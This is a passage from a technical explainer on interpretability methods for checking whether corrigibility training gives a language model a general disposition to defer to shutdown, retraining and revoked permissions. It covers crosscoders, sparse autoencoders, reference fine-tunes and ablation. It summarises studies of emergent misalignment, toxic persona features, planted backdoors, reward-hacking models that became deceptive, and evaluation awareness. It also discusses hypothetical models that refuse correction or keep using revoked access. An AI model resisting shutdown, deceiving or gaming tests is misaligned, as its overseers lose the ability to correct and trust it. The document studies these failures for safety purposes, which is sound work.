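They interpreted these average differences in two ways. Patchscope inserts the average difference into a short prompt to repeat a word, and shows which words the model is then likely to produce. At the most informative position, 20 to 80 per cent of the top 20 words were related to the subject of the training. They also steered the fine-tuned models with the differences. When they steered a model trained on risky financial advice and asked it for a joke about a barista and a physicist, it recommended high-growth stocks.

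Finally, they gave these results to an agent built on GPT-5 and asked it to work out what the training had been about. With five further queries to the models, the agent identified at least the general subject for 91 per cent of the organisms and got most of the details right for 30 per cent. An agent with 50 queries but no activation differences managed 39 per cent and 1 per cent respectively.

### Does a readable trace mean narrow training?

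Such a trace is fairly good evidence that the training examples had something in common. The same researchers found little or no trace after ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, and a weaker trace after training on a single professional domain. They attribute the trace to overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, a model can predict the documents better by representing cakes all the time, even when the text is about something else.

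To test this, they replaced the part of the fine-tuned model's activations along δ with the original model's values. Predictions of the training documents got worse in all three models. Predictions of general text improved in the Qwen and Llama models, as expected if the model had overfit. In the Gemma model they got slightly worse, but replacing unrelated directions had a similar effect.

Narrow training data can produce broad behaviour, though. The models with emergent misalignment carried readable traces of their training subjects but also misbehaved far outside those subjects. A trace of shutdown dialogues in the company's chat model would show only that the dialogues had a common subject, which the company already knew. It would be compatible with a general disposition, a bundle of patches and both of the other hypotheses.

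Mixing in other data removes most of the trace. The researchers kept 40,000 synthetic documents fixed and added up to 80,000 samples of ordinary web text. Adding only 4,000 samples weakened the trace a lot, and in Llama 3.2 1B it fell to the background level. With equal amounts of both, the agent's average grade never exceeded 2 out of 5, the grade for naming the general subject. A few relevant words remained in Qwen3 1.7B at every ratio. The drawback was that the false facts were less firmly implanted, mostly in the Llama model and much less in the other two.

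A model can therefore keep most of what it learned from narrow data with hardly any trace of it, so finding little or no trace does not show that a behaviour is broad. The experiment measured how strongly the models held the false facts, not whether mixing in other data changes how far a behaviour like deference spreads.

Averages over unrelated text may miss corrigibility, because they pick up whatever is active all the time, and a disposition to defer should be active mainly when someone tries to correct the model. A researcher looking for it should therefore also run both models on oversight prompts, in the format the model normally receives.

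### Tracking the features of an existing sparse autoencoder

An average difference mixes everything that changed into one direction. A sparse autoencoder trained on the original model can separate these changes into features. The researcher passes the activations from before and after fine-tuning through the same autoencoder and notes which features became stronger, weaker, active or inactive.

In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B separately on logical inference, school mathematics, refusal of harmful requests, and tool calls, then compared each result with the original model. The raw activations seemed to change little, and their cosine similarity to the originals never fell below 0.96. But in a late layer, the similarity of the autoencoder's feature strengths fell to 0.56 for inference and 0.71 for both mathematics and refusal.

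Two vectors of equal length with a cosine similarity of 0.96 still differ by about 28 per cent of their length (√(2 − 2 × 0.96) ≈ 0.28). Each feature in the autoencoder turns on only above a threshold, so a shift of that size can switch many features on or off.

Chopra then found the main directions of change, pushed the original model's activations slightly along each, and recorded which features switched. Some were obviously related to the task. Others concerned unrelated trivia, and such unrelated features appeared whatever the model was trained on. Refusal training, the closest of the four to corrigibility training, was the only one with more unusual directions of change in the early layer than in the late one (three versus one). A diff of a single middle layer might therefore miss part of what corrigibility training does.

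This method can miss new directions that training created, because the autoencoder has only the original model's features. It would either spread a new direction across several old features or leave it in the reconstruction error. Some of the measured drop in similarity may also come from the autoencoder describing the fine-tuned model less accurately.

### Crosscoders

A crosscoder avoids this blind spot by learning its features from both models together. Jack Lindsey and colleagues introduced the method in 2024. For each token, the encoder reads the activations of both models and computes one strength fⱼ for each feature j. Two decoders then use the same strengths to reconstruct the two sets of activations:

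ĥ_before = Σⱼ fⱼ dⱼ,before + b_before

ĥ_after = Σⱼ fⱼ dⱼ,after + b_after

Each feature therefore has two directions, one per model. The original version trains the crosscoder to minimise

loss = ½‖ε_before‖ + ½‖ε_after‖ + μ Σⱼ fⱼ (‖dⱼ,before‖ + ‖dⱼ,after‖)

where ε is the reconstruction error in each model and ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. The last term, an L1 penalty, makes it expensive to use many features at once.

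If a feature is useless for reconstructing one of the models, the penalty should shrink that model's direction towards zero. Researchers therefore compare the two lengths:

Δ = ½ (1 + (‖d_after‖ − ‖d_before‖) / max(‖d_after‖, ‖d_before‖))

Suppose a feature's direction has length 2.0 after training. If its length before training was 1.8, Δ is 0.55 and the feature counts as shared (0.4 to 0.6). If its length before training was 0.1, Δ is 0.975 and the feature appears to belong only to the trained model (0.9 to 1).

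Another option is to train a sparse autoencoder directly on the differences δ. Taking the difference removes anything identical in both models, but a feature no longer comes with a pair of directions to compare. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) compares this method with a crosscoder in a small model with a planted backdoor.

### How an old feature comes to look new

A feature's direction can have length zero in the original model, as if training had created the feature, even when both models have it. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) identifies two ways the L1 penalty can cause this.

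They call the first Complete Shrinkage, and it affects features that are weaker in the original model. Suppose μ is 0.1, the feature's strength is 1, and the other features together leave an error of length 4 in each model. The feature contributes 0.8 to the original model's activations, at right angles to that error. Leaving it out lengthens the error to √(4² + 0.8²), about 4.08, and adds 0.04 to the loss. Including it in full would add a penalty of 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, and including part of it is no better than leaving it out. Training therefore shrinks the feature's direction for the original model to zero. If the same feature contributes 3 to the trained model's activations, leaving it out adds 0.5 to the loss and including it adds at most 0.3, so training keeps the direction for that model. The feature then looks new, although the original model had it at about a quarter of its strength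 in the trained model.

Latent Decoupling can occur even when the feature is equally strong in both models (the researchers call an entry in the crosscoder's dictionary a "latent"). Suppose the company's model has a feature for "someone with authority wants me to stop", and its direction is the same, with length 1, before and after corrigibility training. Out of 100 texts, the feature is active in both models on 60, only after training on 25, and only before training on 15, with strength 1 whenever it is active. The crosscoder can represent this in two ways.

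| Representation | L1 penalty (divided by μ) | Total activations |
|---|---|---|
| One shared feature (60 texts), one after-only feature (25), one before-only feature (15) | 60 × 2 + 25 + 15 = 160 | 100 |
| One after-only feature (85 texts), one before-only feature (75) | 85 + 75 = 160 | 160 |

Both reconstruct the activations perfectly and have the same penalty, so the loss doesn't favour the first. A researcher who gets the second will find a feature with Δ = 1 that is active in 85 texts and appears to come from the training, even though the original model already had it in 60 of those texts.

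Minder and colleagues propose two remedies. One, Latent Scaling, checks a suspicious feature by finding the multiple β of its after-training direction that best fits each model's activations. The ratio ν = β_before / β_after should be near 0 for a feature that only the trained model has, and near 1 for one that both models have equally. In the example, the original model has the concept in 60 of the 85 texts, so ν is about 0.71, which shows that the label is false. Calculating separate ratios for the reconstruction and the error shows which of the two artifacts is responsible.

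The second remedy replaces the L1 penalty with BatchTopK, a rule that keeps only a fixed number of the strongest activations in each batch of text. The first representation in the table needs 100 activations and the second needs 160, so training now favours the first.

The researchers trained both kinds of crosscoder on Gemma 2 2B before and after chat training. The L1 version labelled 3,176 features as chat-only, but most of them failed the Latent Scaling test. Most of the chat-only features from the BatchTopK version passed. The researchers also added features to the original model's activations, ran the result through the chat model's later layers, and measured how much closer the output came to the chat model's own. Over the first few tokens of a response, the half of the BatchTopK features with the highest Δ closed 50 per cent of the gap, and the other half closed 6 per cent. In the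 L1 crosscoder, Δ did not identify the features with the most effect on the output.

Some of the new features had recognisable triggers, such as false statements by the user. Refusal was divided among several features, including one for requests for harmful instructions and another for stereotypes. About 40 per cent of the chat-only features activated mainly on the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's. This is another reason to keep the chat format when looking for a change that might depend on it.

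Neither remedy settles whether a feature is new. The correct representation in the table still contains an after-only feature, active in 25 texts, for a concept that the model had before training. Latent Scaling would accept it as after-only, with a ν of 0, because the original model did not use the concept in those 25 texts. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish a new feature from an old one that has become active in new places. This matters a good deal for corrigibility, because a developer would hope to find that an old concept of being told to stop now extends to revoked permissions. A researcher can at least check whether the after-only feature points in the same direction as a shared one.

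### Delta-Crosscoder on ten model organisms

BatchTopK creates a difficulty when the fine-tuning is narrow. A small change affects few tokens and contributes little to the reconstruction error, so features common to both models take nearly all the places. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, changed the training to deal with this. They set aside 20 per cent of the dictionary for shared features and added a loss that only the remaining features z can reduce:

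L_Δ = ‖(h_after − h_before) − (D_after − D_before) z‖²

Here D_after and D_before contain the two sets of decoder directions. The researchers also had the original and the fine-tuned model each answer 100,000 general prompts, then ran both models on all the answers, so that the crosscoder's data would include text affected by the fine-tuning.

They tested the method on six models with emergent misalignment, two with false facts, one trained on a secret word and one with a love of cats. For each model, they took the three non-shared features whose directions had grown the most relative to the original model. They steered with each feature and read the texts that activated it most strongly. They counted a model as a success if both checks tied a feature to the trained behaviour.

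By this standard, Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten organisms, and an earlier crosscoder with designated shared features succeeded on six. Kassem and colleagues report four successes for each of two BatchTopK crosscoders, although they list five when describing one of them.

"Ten out of ten" means that the method found a feature connected to the training each time, but the standard was lenient in places, and in some cases the feature controlled the behaviour only partly. Steering the cat model had weak and inconsistent effects on unrelated prompts, and the effects became clearer only when the researchers asked for its favourite animal. Steering the secret-word model produced riddles but never the word itself, which appeared only in the texts that activated the feature strongly. Using the simpler activation differences worked about as well for identifying the training subject, and better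 for the cat model, though this relied on an agent that could question the models.

Kassem and colleagues also compared two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. On a scale where 0.5 means equal directions in both models, every non-shared feature lay between 0.492 and 0.506, so the method does not produce false differences between identical models. But this is an easy test. A model fine-tuned on irrelevant data does differ from its original, and the method could correctly detect those differences without finding anything about the trait under study.

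### New features or new uses of old ones

The older view is that fine-tuning mostly adjusts how a model uses what it already has. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) supported this view in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*. They studied small transformers whose abilities they knew exactly, having built those abilities in or taught them from an artificial grammar. Fine-tuning usually left the old ability intact and added a small transformation on top, which they called a wrapper. Removing a few weights or neurons, or training for a few steps on the original data, could restore the old behaviour. They found similar results in language models trained on simple children's stories.

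The results in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) are more mixed. The paper describes a crosscoder trained on three models at once: a base model, a version fine-tuned on example answers, and a version trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good outputs. In Qwen3-4B and Qwen2.5-7B, training on examples produced many features that belonged strongly to the fine-tuned model. Reinforcement learning produced far fewer and mainly changed the weight of shared features. If this holds for corrigibility, training on the company's dialogues would be more likely to add features than rewarding the model for deferring. But a feature that the crosscoder assigns to the fine-tuned model may still be an old concept that is active in new places.

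Theoretical results also conflict, depending on the setting. In the simplified model analysed in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026), a feature with zero strength at the start of fine-tuning stays at zero however long training lasts. Fine-tuning can only distort features the network already has, unless its earlier training included data of the new kind. *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) shows that another simple kind of network can learn a missing feature completely. Two of the fine-tuning methods tested there did so. A third had partly learned the feature after 5,000 passes through the data, but not by pass 160, when its predictions on test data were best and training would usually stop.

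Experiments by Kassem and colleagues provide some evidence of reuse in full-sized language models. Steering the original models with directions found in the fine-tuned ones often produced the trained behaviour. For example, one original model correctly denied that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F, but endorsed the claim when steered. Its later layers could evidently act on that direction before fine-tuning. This doesn't show that the original model ever used the direction without steering, since steering can force activations into states that ordinary text would never produce.

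Reuse is probably the better default assumption for a short fine-tune on a few thousand dialogues, but it applies to fine-tuning in general and provides little information about any one feature.

### Why reuse does not mean a patch

Jain and colleagues give a good argument against treating a new feature as a real change of character and an adjusted old one as a superficial patch, although the word "wrapper" encourages that reading.

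In one experiment, Jain and colleagues started with a network that could count how often one letter, say *a*, occurred in a string. They fine-tuned it to count *b*, using strings in which the number of *b*s always exceeded the number of *a*s by a fixed amount, say three. The network could get every training example right by counting the *a*s and adding three, but for a string with four *a*s and four *b*s, that method gives seven instead of four. They call such an ability weakly relevant to the new task. A strongly relevant ability, such as being able to count any letter, can be adjusted to give correct answers on the whole range of inputs, not just those in the training set.

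Whether a feature existed before fine-tuning doesn't show how widely it operates, so the two have to be tested separately. A language model is trained on a lot of text about people accepting correction and handing over work, so corrigibility training could connect its behaviour to a broad concept it already has. Something similar seems to happen in emergent misalignment, where pre-existing persona features contribute to broad misbehaviour. But training could also connect the behaviour to an old feature for talk of servers going offline, which would make it a context-specific patch. A new feature could be just as narrow, such as a detector for the exact phrasing of a company's shutdown announcements.

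### Removing what any training would change

The trivia that Chopra found among the changed features would also appear in a diff of the company's model. So would the effects of short answers, a polite tone and a few thousand steps of training on anything. A reference fine-tune, such as the one Kaplan trained on correct medical advice, undergoes these changes too, and subtracting its diff removes them:

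(h_trained − h_original) − (h_reference − h_original) = h_trained − h_reference

The original model cancels out, so the researcher can compare the two fine-tunes directly or train a crosscoder on them. The original is still useful for interpreting the differences. A feature could be stronger in the trained model than in the reference because corrigibility training strengthened it or because the reference data weakened it, and the researcher needs the original to tell which happened.

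Suppose the company's reference data consists of equally short and polite dialogues about opening hours. Average feature strengths on a fixed set of prompts change as follows (the figures are invented).

| Candidate feature | Corrigibility training | Reference fine-tune | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, polite replies | +2.1 | +2.0 | +0.1 |
| Nineteenth-century railways | −0.8 | −0.7 | −0.1 |
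| Someone asks the model to stop | +1.4 | +0.2 | +1.2 |
| Agreement with the speaker | +1.6 | +0.3 | +1.3 |

The first two features drop off the list, but agreement remains and ranks first, because people asking about opening hours give the model nothing to agree to. A second reference fine-tune would help, using dialogues in which the model agrees to requests unrelated to oversight, such as moving a meeting. If agreement also rose by 1.5 in that model, it would drop off the list, and the request to stop would remain. A reference fine-tune removes only the changes that its own data also causes, so what counts as background depends largely on the choice of data.

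Random variation between training runs will also remain, so the researcher still needs to train more than one copy of each model. A three-model crosscoder like the one in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* could represent features of the original, reference and trained models in one dictionary, so the researcher wouldn't have to match features between separate diffs.

### A list of candidates

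At this point the researcher has perhaps a dozen features that corrigibility training changed and the reference fine-tunes did not. Each has a label, such as "someone asks the model to stop", which a person or a language model usually wrote after reading the texts that activate the feature most.

A convincing label does not establish that the model uses the feature, or even that the direction is special. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes an experiment in which people looked for patterns in sets of sentences that most strongly activated parts of a language model. They found a pattern in 80 per cent of the sets for real components of the activations and 82 per cent of the sets for random directions, compared with 14 per cent of the sets of randomly chosen sentences. The features may also depend on the autoencoder's random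 starting point. In one comparison the survey describes, 94 per cent of the features from one run had a close match in a second, but other studies found less agreement, so a candidate that appears in only one run deserves less trust.

The list also doesn't yet show whether any candidate is general. If the researcher computed the diff on shutdown dialogues, every candidate is on the list because it is active in those dialogues. The candidate labeled "Someone asks the model to stop" might also be active when an operator revokes a database permission, or it might respond only to the word "shutdown".

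## Check whether one feature is active across different oversight situations

A researcher can test a candidate feature, such as "someone asks the model to stop", by measuring its activation in many kinds of oversight situation, including kinds not used in the diff. If the feature belongs to a general disposition to defer, its activation should rise after corrigibility training in every kind of oversight situation, and rise more there than in matched prompts without oversight. It should also track whether the model decides to defer, and stay low when a prompt merely mentions shutdowns or permissions.

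For one kind of oversight k, such as revoked permissions, the comparison with matched prompts is

gain(k) = [A_trained(k) − A_reference(k)] − [M_trained(k) − M_reference(k)]

where A is the feature's average activation on oversight prompts of that kind and M is its average on the matched prompts. The gain should be positive for every k, so the smallest gain matters more than the average. The first bracket should be positive by itself too, because a fall on the matched prompts would also produce a gain. To check that the feature follows the decision, the researcher compares prompts of the same kind on which the trained model defers and does not defer.

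### Writing the matched prompts

An oversight prompt differs from an ordinary one in several ways, so it needs more than one comparison prompt. Suppose the oversight prompt is a message from the operator, "Your write access to the orders database ends now". An ordinary instruction from the same operator, such as "Add the March figures to the orders database", tests whether the feature responds to any instruction. The question "How do I end a colleague's write access?" tests whether it responds to the topic of removing access. Sending the original message from a stranger tests whether the sender's authority matters. All the prompts should have about the same format and length.

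The researcher should read the activation at the last token of the prompt, before the model begins its answer. Otherwise a feature for words like "understood" would seem to track the decision when it only reflects the wording of the reply. The test also needs some answers in which the model refuses to defer. A well-trained model may give few of these, so the scenarios may have to be harder than those in training. By sampling twenty answers per prompt, the researcher can check whether the model defers more often on prompts where the feature is stronger.

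Suppose the company's model defers on 90 per cent of oversight prompts, and the researcher measures three candidate features. The table shows the percentage of prompts on which each feature is active (the figures are invented). Every column of figures after the first describes the trained model.

| Candidate feature | Oversight, reference fine-tune | Oversight | Ordinary instructions | Same subject, no correction | Oversight, model defers | Oversight, model refuses |
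|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone gives an instruction | 82 | 90 | 85 | 30 | 90 | 90 |
| Talk of stopping software | 60 | 88 | 12 | 86 | 88 | 87 |
| Someone with authority corrects the model | 35 | 82 | 7 | 9 | 88 | 28 |

The instruction feature is active on 90 per cent of oversight prompts but also on 85 per cent of ordinary instructions, so it fails to distinguish them usefully. In an equal mix of the two, knowing that the feature was active would raise the probability of oversight from 50 to only 51.4 per cent. Knowing that the authority feature was active would raise it to 92 per cent. The software feature distinguishes oversight prompts well from ordinary instructions, but not from questions on the same subject.

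A model's activations can contain information about a scenario's subject even when steering hardly ever changes the model's decision, as Davaripour found with a small Qwen model. Separately from his steering direction, he trained a classifier on the activations to detect shutdown scenarios. It detected 72 of 96 held-out shutdown scenarios, all from families absent from its training, and wrongly flagged 8 of 96 controls.

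### OpenAI's toxic persona feature

The most complete example of a shared feature found by diffing comes from research on emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on narrow sets of bad answers. One set contained insecure code, and the others contained wrong advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Each set had about 6,000 examples and a matching set of correct answers, which the researchers used to fine-tune a reference model for each field.

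"Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment" trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's middle-layer activations, using text from the model's original training data. It then gave 44 prompts that might bring out misbehaviour, such as a request for quick ways to make money, to the models from before and after fine-tuning. It ranked the features by how much their average activation had risen and steered GPT-4o with each of the top 1,000. It kept the ten that produced the most misalignment while leaving no more than 10 per cent of answers incoherent.

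The most effective feature was number 10 in the ranking. In ordinary text it is most active on quotations from morally dubious characters, and it is also strongly active on jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round safety training) that tell the model to adopt a persona. The researchers named it the "toxic persona" feature. The change in its activation separated every misaligned model from every aligned one across the fields they tested. Steering GPT-4o towards it produced malicious answers in the style of a cartoon villain, and steering the misaligned models away from it suppressed their misbehaviour.

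This is strong evidence that nine kinds of bad training data act partly through the same feature. Wang and colleagues mainly varied the training data and averaged over the same 44 prompts, but a developer checking for corrigibility wants to know whether one set of training data raises a feature in many kinds of test situation. The 44 prompts cover a wide range of subjects, and the feature could separate the models even on a single prompt, but the study does not report a gain for each kind of situation.

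The feature's activation also rose before the behaviour appeared. It increased substantially when only 5 per cent of the training examples were bad, though the model still scored zero for misalignment. It was also higher in a model that had learned to cheat on coding problems. That model scored zero on the main test but was more deceptive on others. The researchers see this as a possible early warning. In the company's model, however, a feature for deference could rise similarly while the model kept using the old password.

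Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they studied a fairly easy case. They already knew what the misbehaviour was, another model could grade it, and the fine-tuning was short and narrow. Corrigibility may be harder to study in all these ways, particularly if a developer mixes the relevant examples into a long course of other training.

### Shared features in open models

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, ran a similar search in four open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on subtly harmful medical, legal or security answers and compared it with the same model fine-tuned on good answers in the same field. Although this comparison controlled for subject, most of the 200 features whose activation rose the most had no apparent connection with alignment. Many responded to the structure of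 the conversation or to particular tokens.

The researchers used the features' labels to choose 126 candidates across the four models, preferring those that had changed in more than one field. Of these, 25 produced misalignment when used to steer well-behaved models. In Gemma 3 27B, steering with a "harmful jailbreak persona" feature raised the misalignment rate to 62 per cent, compared with at most 35 per cent from the harmful training itself. How much a feature's activation changed did not predict how well the feature worked for steering.

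As a control, they steered three of the models with 50 features each, drawn at random from the same top 200. Each feature's highest misalignment rate averaged 0.2 per cent or less among the random features and between 2 and 5 per cent among the chosen ones. The labels therefore helped to find features that affect behaviour, even though labels are generally weak evidence.

A feature that can produce a behaviour may not be the one that training used. Vetter and colleagues steered misaligned Qwen and Gemma 2 models away from the features that most strongly induced misalignment, but this did not restore good behaviour across the three fields.

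### Decomposing a corrigibility vector

Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024) used corrigibility as their main example in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* They built a steering vector for Gemma 2 2B from multiple-choice questions, each shown once with the corrigible answer and once with the other answer. They subtracted the second set of activations from the first and averaged over 290 pairs. Then they passed the vector through a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features to see which features made it up.

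The corrigibility vector gave nearly the same result as a vector of zeros. The top feature had a strength of 95.0 for the corrigibility vector and 89.1 for the zeros, and four of the top five features were the same. The top two features were also the same for the other six behaviours tested, including sycophancy and refusal.

The encoder, a = σ(zE + b), causes this. A steering vector is much shorter than the activations the autoencoder was trained on, so the fixed term b outweighs zE. Making the vector longer does not solve this, because ordinary activations contain a component that is present whatever the text, and training sets b to cancel it. Subtracting one set of activations from another removes that component, so b is no longer offset and shows up as features.

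A second problem is that an autoencoder's feature strengths cannot be negative, but describing a difference between activations often requires negative strengths. About 51 per cent of the features active on these prompts were stronger with the incorrigible answer. The decomposition either gives such a feature a strength of zero or attributes the vector to a different feature that points the opposite way. For example, feature 14004 was strong on incorrigible answers. Feature 3517, which points in nearly the opposite direction (cosine similarity −0.82), was rarely active on either answer, yet it appeared in the decomposition as part of corrigibility.

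This suggests that a search limited to rising features could miss much of what corrigibility training does. Accepting a shutdown may consist partly of objecting less. The researcher should therefore also test falling features, using the same conditions with the signs reversed.

Mayne and colleagues propose passing each set of activations through the autoencoder before subtracting, although they did not test this. In model diffing, both studies of persona features encoded each model's activations before comparing them, which avoids these two problems. Passing the activation difference δ through an ordinary autoencoder would cause both.

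In the later paper *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) paired each activation from one set of texts with the most similar activation from a contrasting set, subtracted one from the other, and trained a small autoencoder on the differences. Their decoder has no fixed term, so every reconstruction is a sum of learned directions. They report that a vector for unsafe answers contained components related to rejecting requests, and that removing these changed the model's behaviour in a targeted way. They tried the method on biomedical questions and unsafe answers. It has not yet been shown to separate deference from agreement in a corrigibility vector.

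### Deference, software and agreement

Another weakness of this corrigibility experiment is that its training questions all ask whether a language model will accept a change to its behaviour. In one, the user proposes making the model less helpful to people on free subscriptions and asks the model to consent. Mayne and colleagues warn that the vector may therefore include features for computing and language models, though they did not check this.

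Both halves of a pair contain the same question, so the subject alone should mostly cancel, but a response that occurs only with that subject would not. For instance, the vector could represent "approve a software change" and have no connection with handing over a half-finished job. It could also just represent saying yes, because the corrigible answer to the subscription question is "Yes, I consent".

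Better questions would separate these possibilities. For example, the corrigible answer to "Do you want to keep your write access after I've asked you to give it up?" is no. Other questions could use corrections that have little to do with software, such as an editor taking a model off an article. The choice of questions can matter a lot. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) cites earlier evidence that the source dataset often explains steering performance better than the model does.

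### Evaluation features that tracked format

It is just as easy to mistake a feature that tracks a prompt's format for one that tracks oversight. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar et al., 2026) looked for features that Gemma 3 1B might use to represent that a prompt is a test. It used Viliana Devbunova's prompt set, in which test and real-use content each appear in both benchmark and casual formats.

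Averaged over all the prompts, feature 547 had a strength of 23.1 on tests and 15.9 on real use, which made it look like a feature for evaluation, but the breakdown by format gives a different picture. Each format has two real-use figures because it had two sets of real-use prompts.

| Feature | Benchmark format, test | Benchmark format, real use | Casual format, test | Casual format, real use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
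| 547 | 1.6 | 1.0 and 2.7 | 44.6 | 46.6 and 13.8 |
| 134 | 34.9 | 27.7 and 33.3 | 49.3 | 37.1 and 44.1 |
| 15800 | 12.3 | 1.5 and 1.7 | 0.04 | 1.1 and 1.0 |

Feature 547 depends mainly on the format. It is almost inactive on anything in benchmark format, and its two figures for casual real-use prompts differ so much that something else must affect it too. Feature 134 is slightly stronger on tests than on real use in both formats, but changing the format usually makes a larger difference. Feature 15800 is strong only when the prompt is a test in benchmark format. A corrigibility feature that was similarly active only for shutdown requests in chat would point to a patch or a gated disposition.

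The researchers stress that this was an exploratory pilot on one very small model. Their other experiments indicate that format does not explain everything. In Gemma 2 9B, a classifier trained on activations for the original prompts still distinguished tests from real use almost perfectly on rewritten prompts, even though the rewrites pushed the model's own answers below chance. A simpler classifier based on average differences, the usual quick method of finding a direction, stayed near chance.

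For corrigibility, the same crossed design would put oversight and ordinary instructions in both chat and agent formats. Within each format, the feature should be more active on oversight instructions than on ordinary ones.

### Five intended traits and one axis of agency

A different difficulty arose in a study of agent behaviour, where steering several supposedly distinct traits had the same effect. In *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, Yap (2026) made steering vectors for five traits in an open Qwen model with 35 billion parameters and tested them on 50 tasks in which the model could use tools or ask the user for help. The table shows how many standard deviations each vector moved each of three measures.

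| Intended trait | Never asks the user | Number of other tool calls | Share of calls that run code or write files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Eagerness to use tools | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.45 |
| Persistence | 1.29 | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| Risk calibration | 1.29 | 0.26 | 0.40 |
| Deference | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.65 |

All five vectors made the model ask the user less, including the one for deference. Yap concludes that they mostly move the model along one axis, from deferring to the user to acting independently. This seems reasonable for autonomy, eagerness and deference, since calls to other tools rose. It is less convincing for persistence and risk, because a model that makes no tool calls also counts as never asking the user. Even with the risk vector at its best setting, the model made no tool calls on 70 per cent of the tasks, compared with 38 per cent without steering.

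The deference result may also come from a mismatch between the vector and the measure. Yap built the vector from prompts about following instructions literally, avoiding challenges and holding back suggestions, but measured deference by whether the model asked the user for help. A model that follows its instructions literally may have less reason to ask.

The five vectors did not share a direction inside the model. Their cosine similarities were all below 0.09, although most of the vectors belonged to different layers, which makes those comparisons hard to interpret. The one pair from the same layer, eagerness and risk, had a similarity of about −0.07. Similar effects on behaviour therefore cannot show that a single feature causes them. If steering made the company's model accept shutdown, monitoring and a revoked permission, it might only have made the model less active, so the researcher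 should also check that the model still finishes ordinary tasks.

### A shared detector with separate rules

A bundle of patches can come close to meeting the whole criterion if the patches share a detector. Suppose corrigibility training strengthens one feature for "the operator is changing how the model works", and later layers combine it with separate rules for each subject:

deference = detector × (shutdown rule + retraining rule + monitoring rule)

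The detector's activation rises in every kind of oversight situation and stays low on matched prompts without oversight. It also partly tracks the model's decision, because no rule takes effect when the detector is inactive. But when the operator revokes a permission, the model carries on even though the detector is active, because it has no rule for permissions.

The most informative finding would be a kind of correction on which the feature is strong but the model does not defer. A model with a general disposition to defer could also behave this way, for example if high stakes outweighed the disposition. Steering the feature further up in that situation should help distinguish the two cases. A strong enough push should produce some deference if the disposition is general, but little if the model has separate rules, because no rule connects the feature to deference on that kind of correction.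 If the tests cover only the three subjects with rules, a patched model will look like one with a general disposition.

### One concept in several features

A general disposition can fail this check if the autoencoder splits one concept into several features. With a large dictionary, the concept "someone with authority corrects the model" might become one feature for shutdowns and another for permissions. Each would be active only in its own kind of situation, as we would also expect of patches.

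The OpenAI study contains a likely example. Three of its ten features concern sarcasm. One is most active on long passages of bad advice, one on reported speech and one on quotations from fictional characters. In chat data, all three respond most strongly to instructions to be a sarcastic assistant. Their directions are more similar than those of random features, but not identical. They also have somewhat different effects, and different training data made different ones more active, so they are probably not exact duplicates.

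A behaviour can also spread over far more than three features. In Yap's deference vector, 70 features account for half of the squared length and 453 for 95 per cent. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) notes that many steering methods assume a single direction can control a behaviour. A researcher who looks for one feature active in every oversight situation makes a similar assumption.

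One remedy is to test a group of features together. Suppose one feature is active on 85 per cent of shutdown prompts and 4 per cent of permission prompts, and another on 3 and 80 per cent. At least one of them is active on at least 80 per cent of each kind of prompt. But with enough features, a researcher could assemble a group that covers any set of prompts, even if the model has only learned separate patches. The features in the group should therefore have similar directions, and steering with the shutdown feature should increase deference on permission prompts too. It also helps to choose the group using some kinds of oversight and test it on others.

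Training may create a general disposition without changing how strongly the feature activates. The original model may already represent "someone with authority wants this stopped" as strongly as the trained model does, and training may only change how later layers use it. The researcher can check by steering the trained model and the reference fine-tune along that feature by the same amount. If the trained model's deference changes much more than the reference's, training has probably altered how the model uses the feature.

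## Remove the feature and test behaviour in held-out scenarios

A feature can be active in every kind of oversight situation and still have no effect on what the model does. To test for an effect, the researcher removes the feature while the model runs and counts how often the model still defers. If the feature belongs to a general disposition, deference should fall in held-out scenarios as well as in the situations where the researcher found the feature.

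### Projecting out one direction or several

Ablating a single direction u of length one replaces an activation vector h with h − (h·u)u. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* gives a version for several directions at once. If the rows of a matrix V are the directions, then

P = Vᵀ(VVᵀ)†V

h′ = (I − P)h

P picks out the part of h that lies in the span of the directions, and the pseudoinverse (†) makes this work even when the directions overlap.

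Removing the average of the patches' directions is a poor substitute for removing each direction. Suppose the company's model has three patches, for shutdown, retraining and monitoring, and each uses its own direction at right angles to the others. On a shutdown prompt, only the shutdown patch is active, with strength 3. Projecting out the average of the three directions reduces that strength only to 2, while projecting out all three reduces it to 0.

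Removing a feature (ablation) tests whether the behaviour depends on it, and adding the feature (steering) tests whether it is enough to produce the behaviour. A researcher with a reference fine-tune can remove the feature from the corrigibility-trained model and add it to the reference.

### The share of the training effect removed

A fall in deference is easier to interpret as a fraction of what training added:

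share removed = (tuned − ablated) / (tuned − base)

Here "tuned" is the trained model's rate of deference, "ablated" is its rate with the feature removed, and "base" is the rate without corrigibility training. You can measure "base" on the original model, but a reference fine-tune is better.

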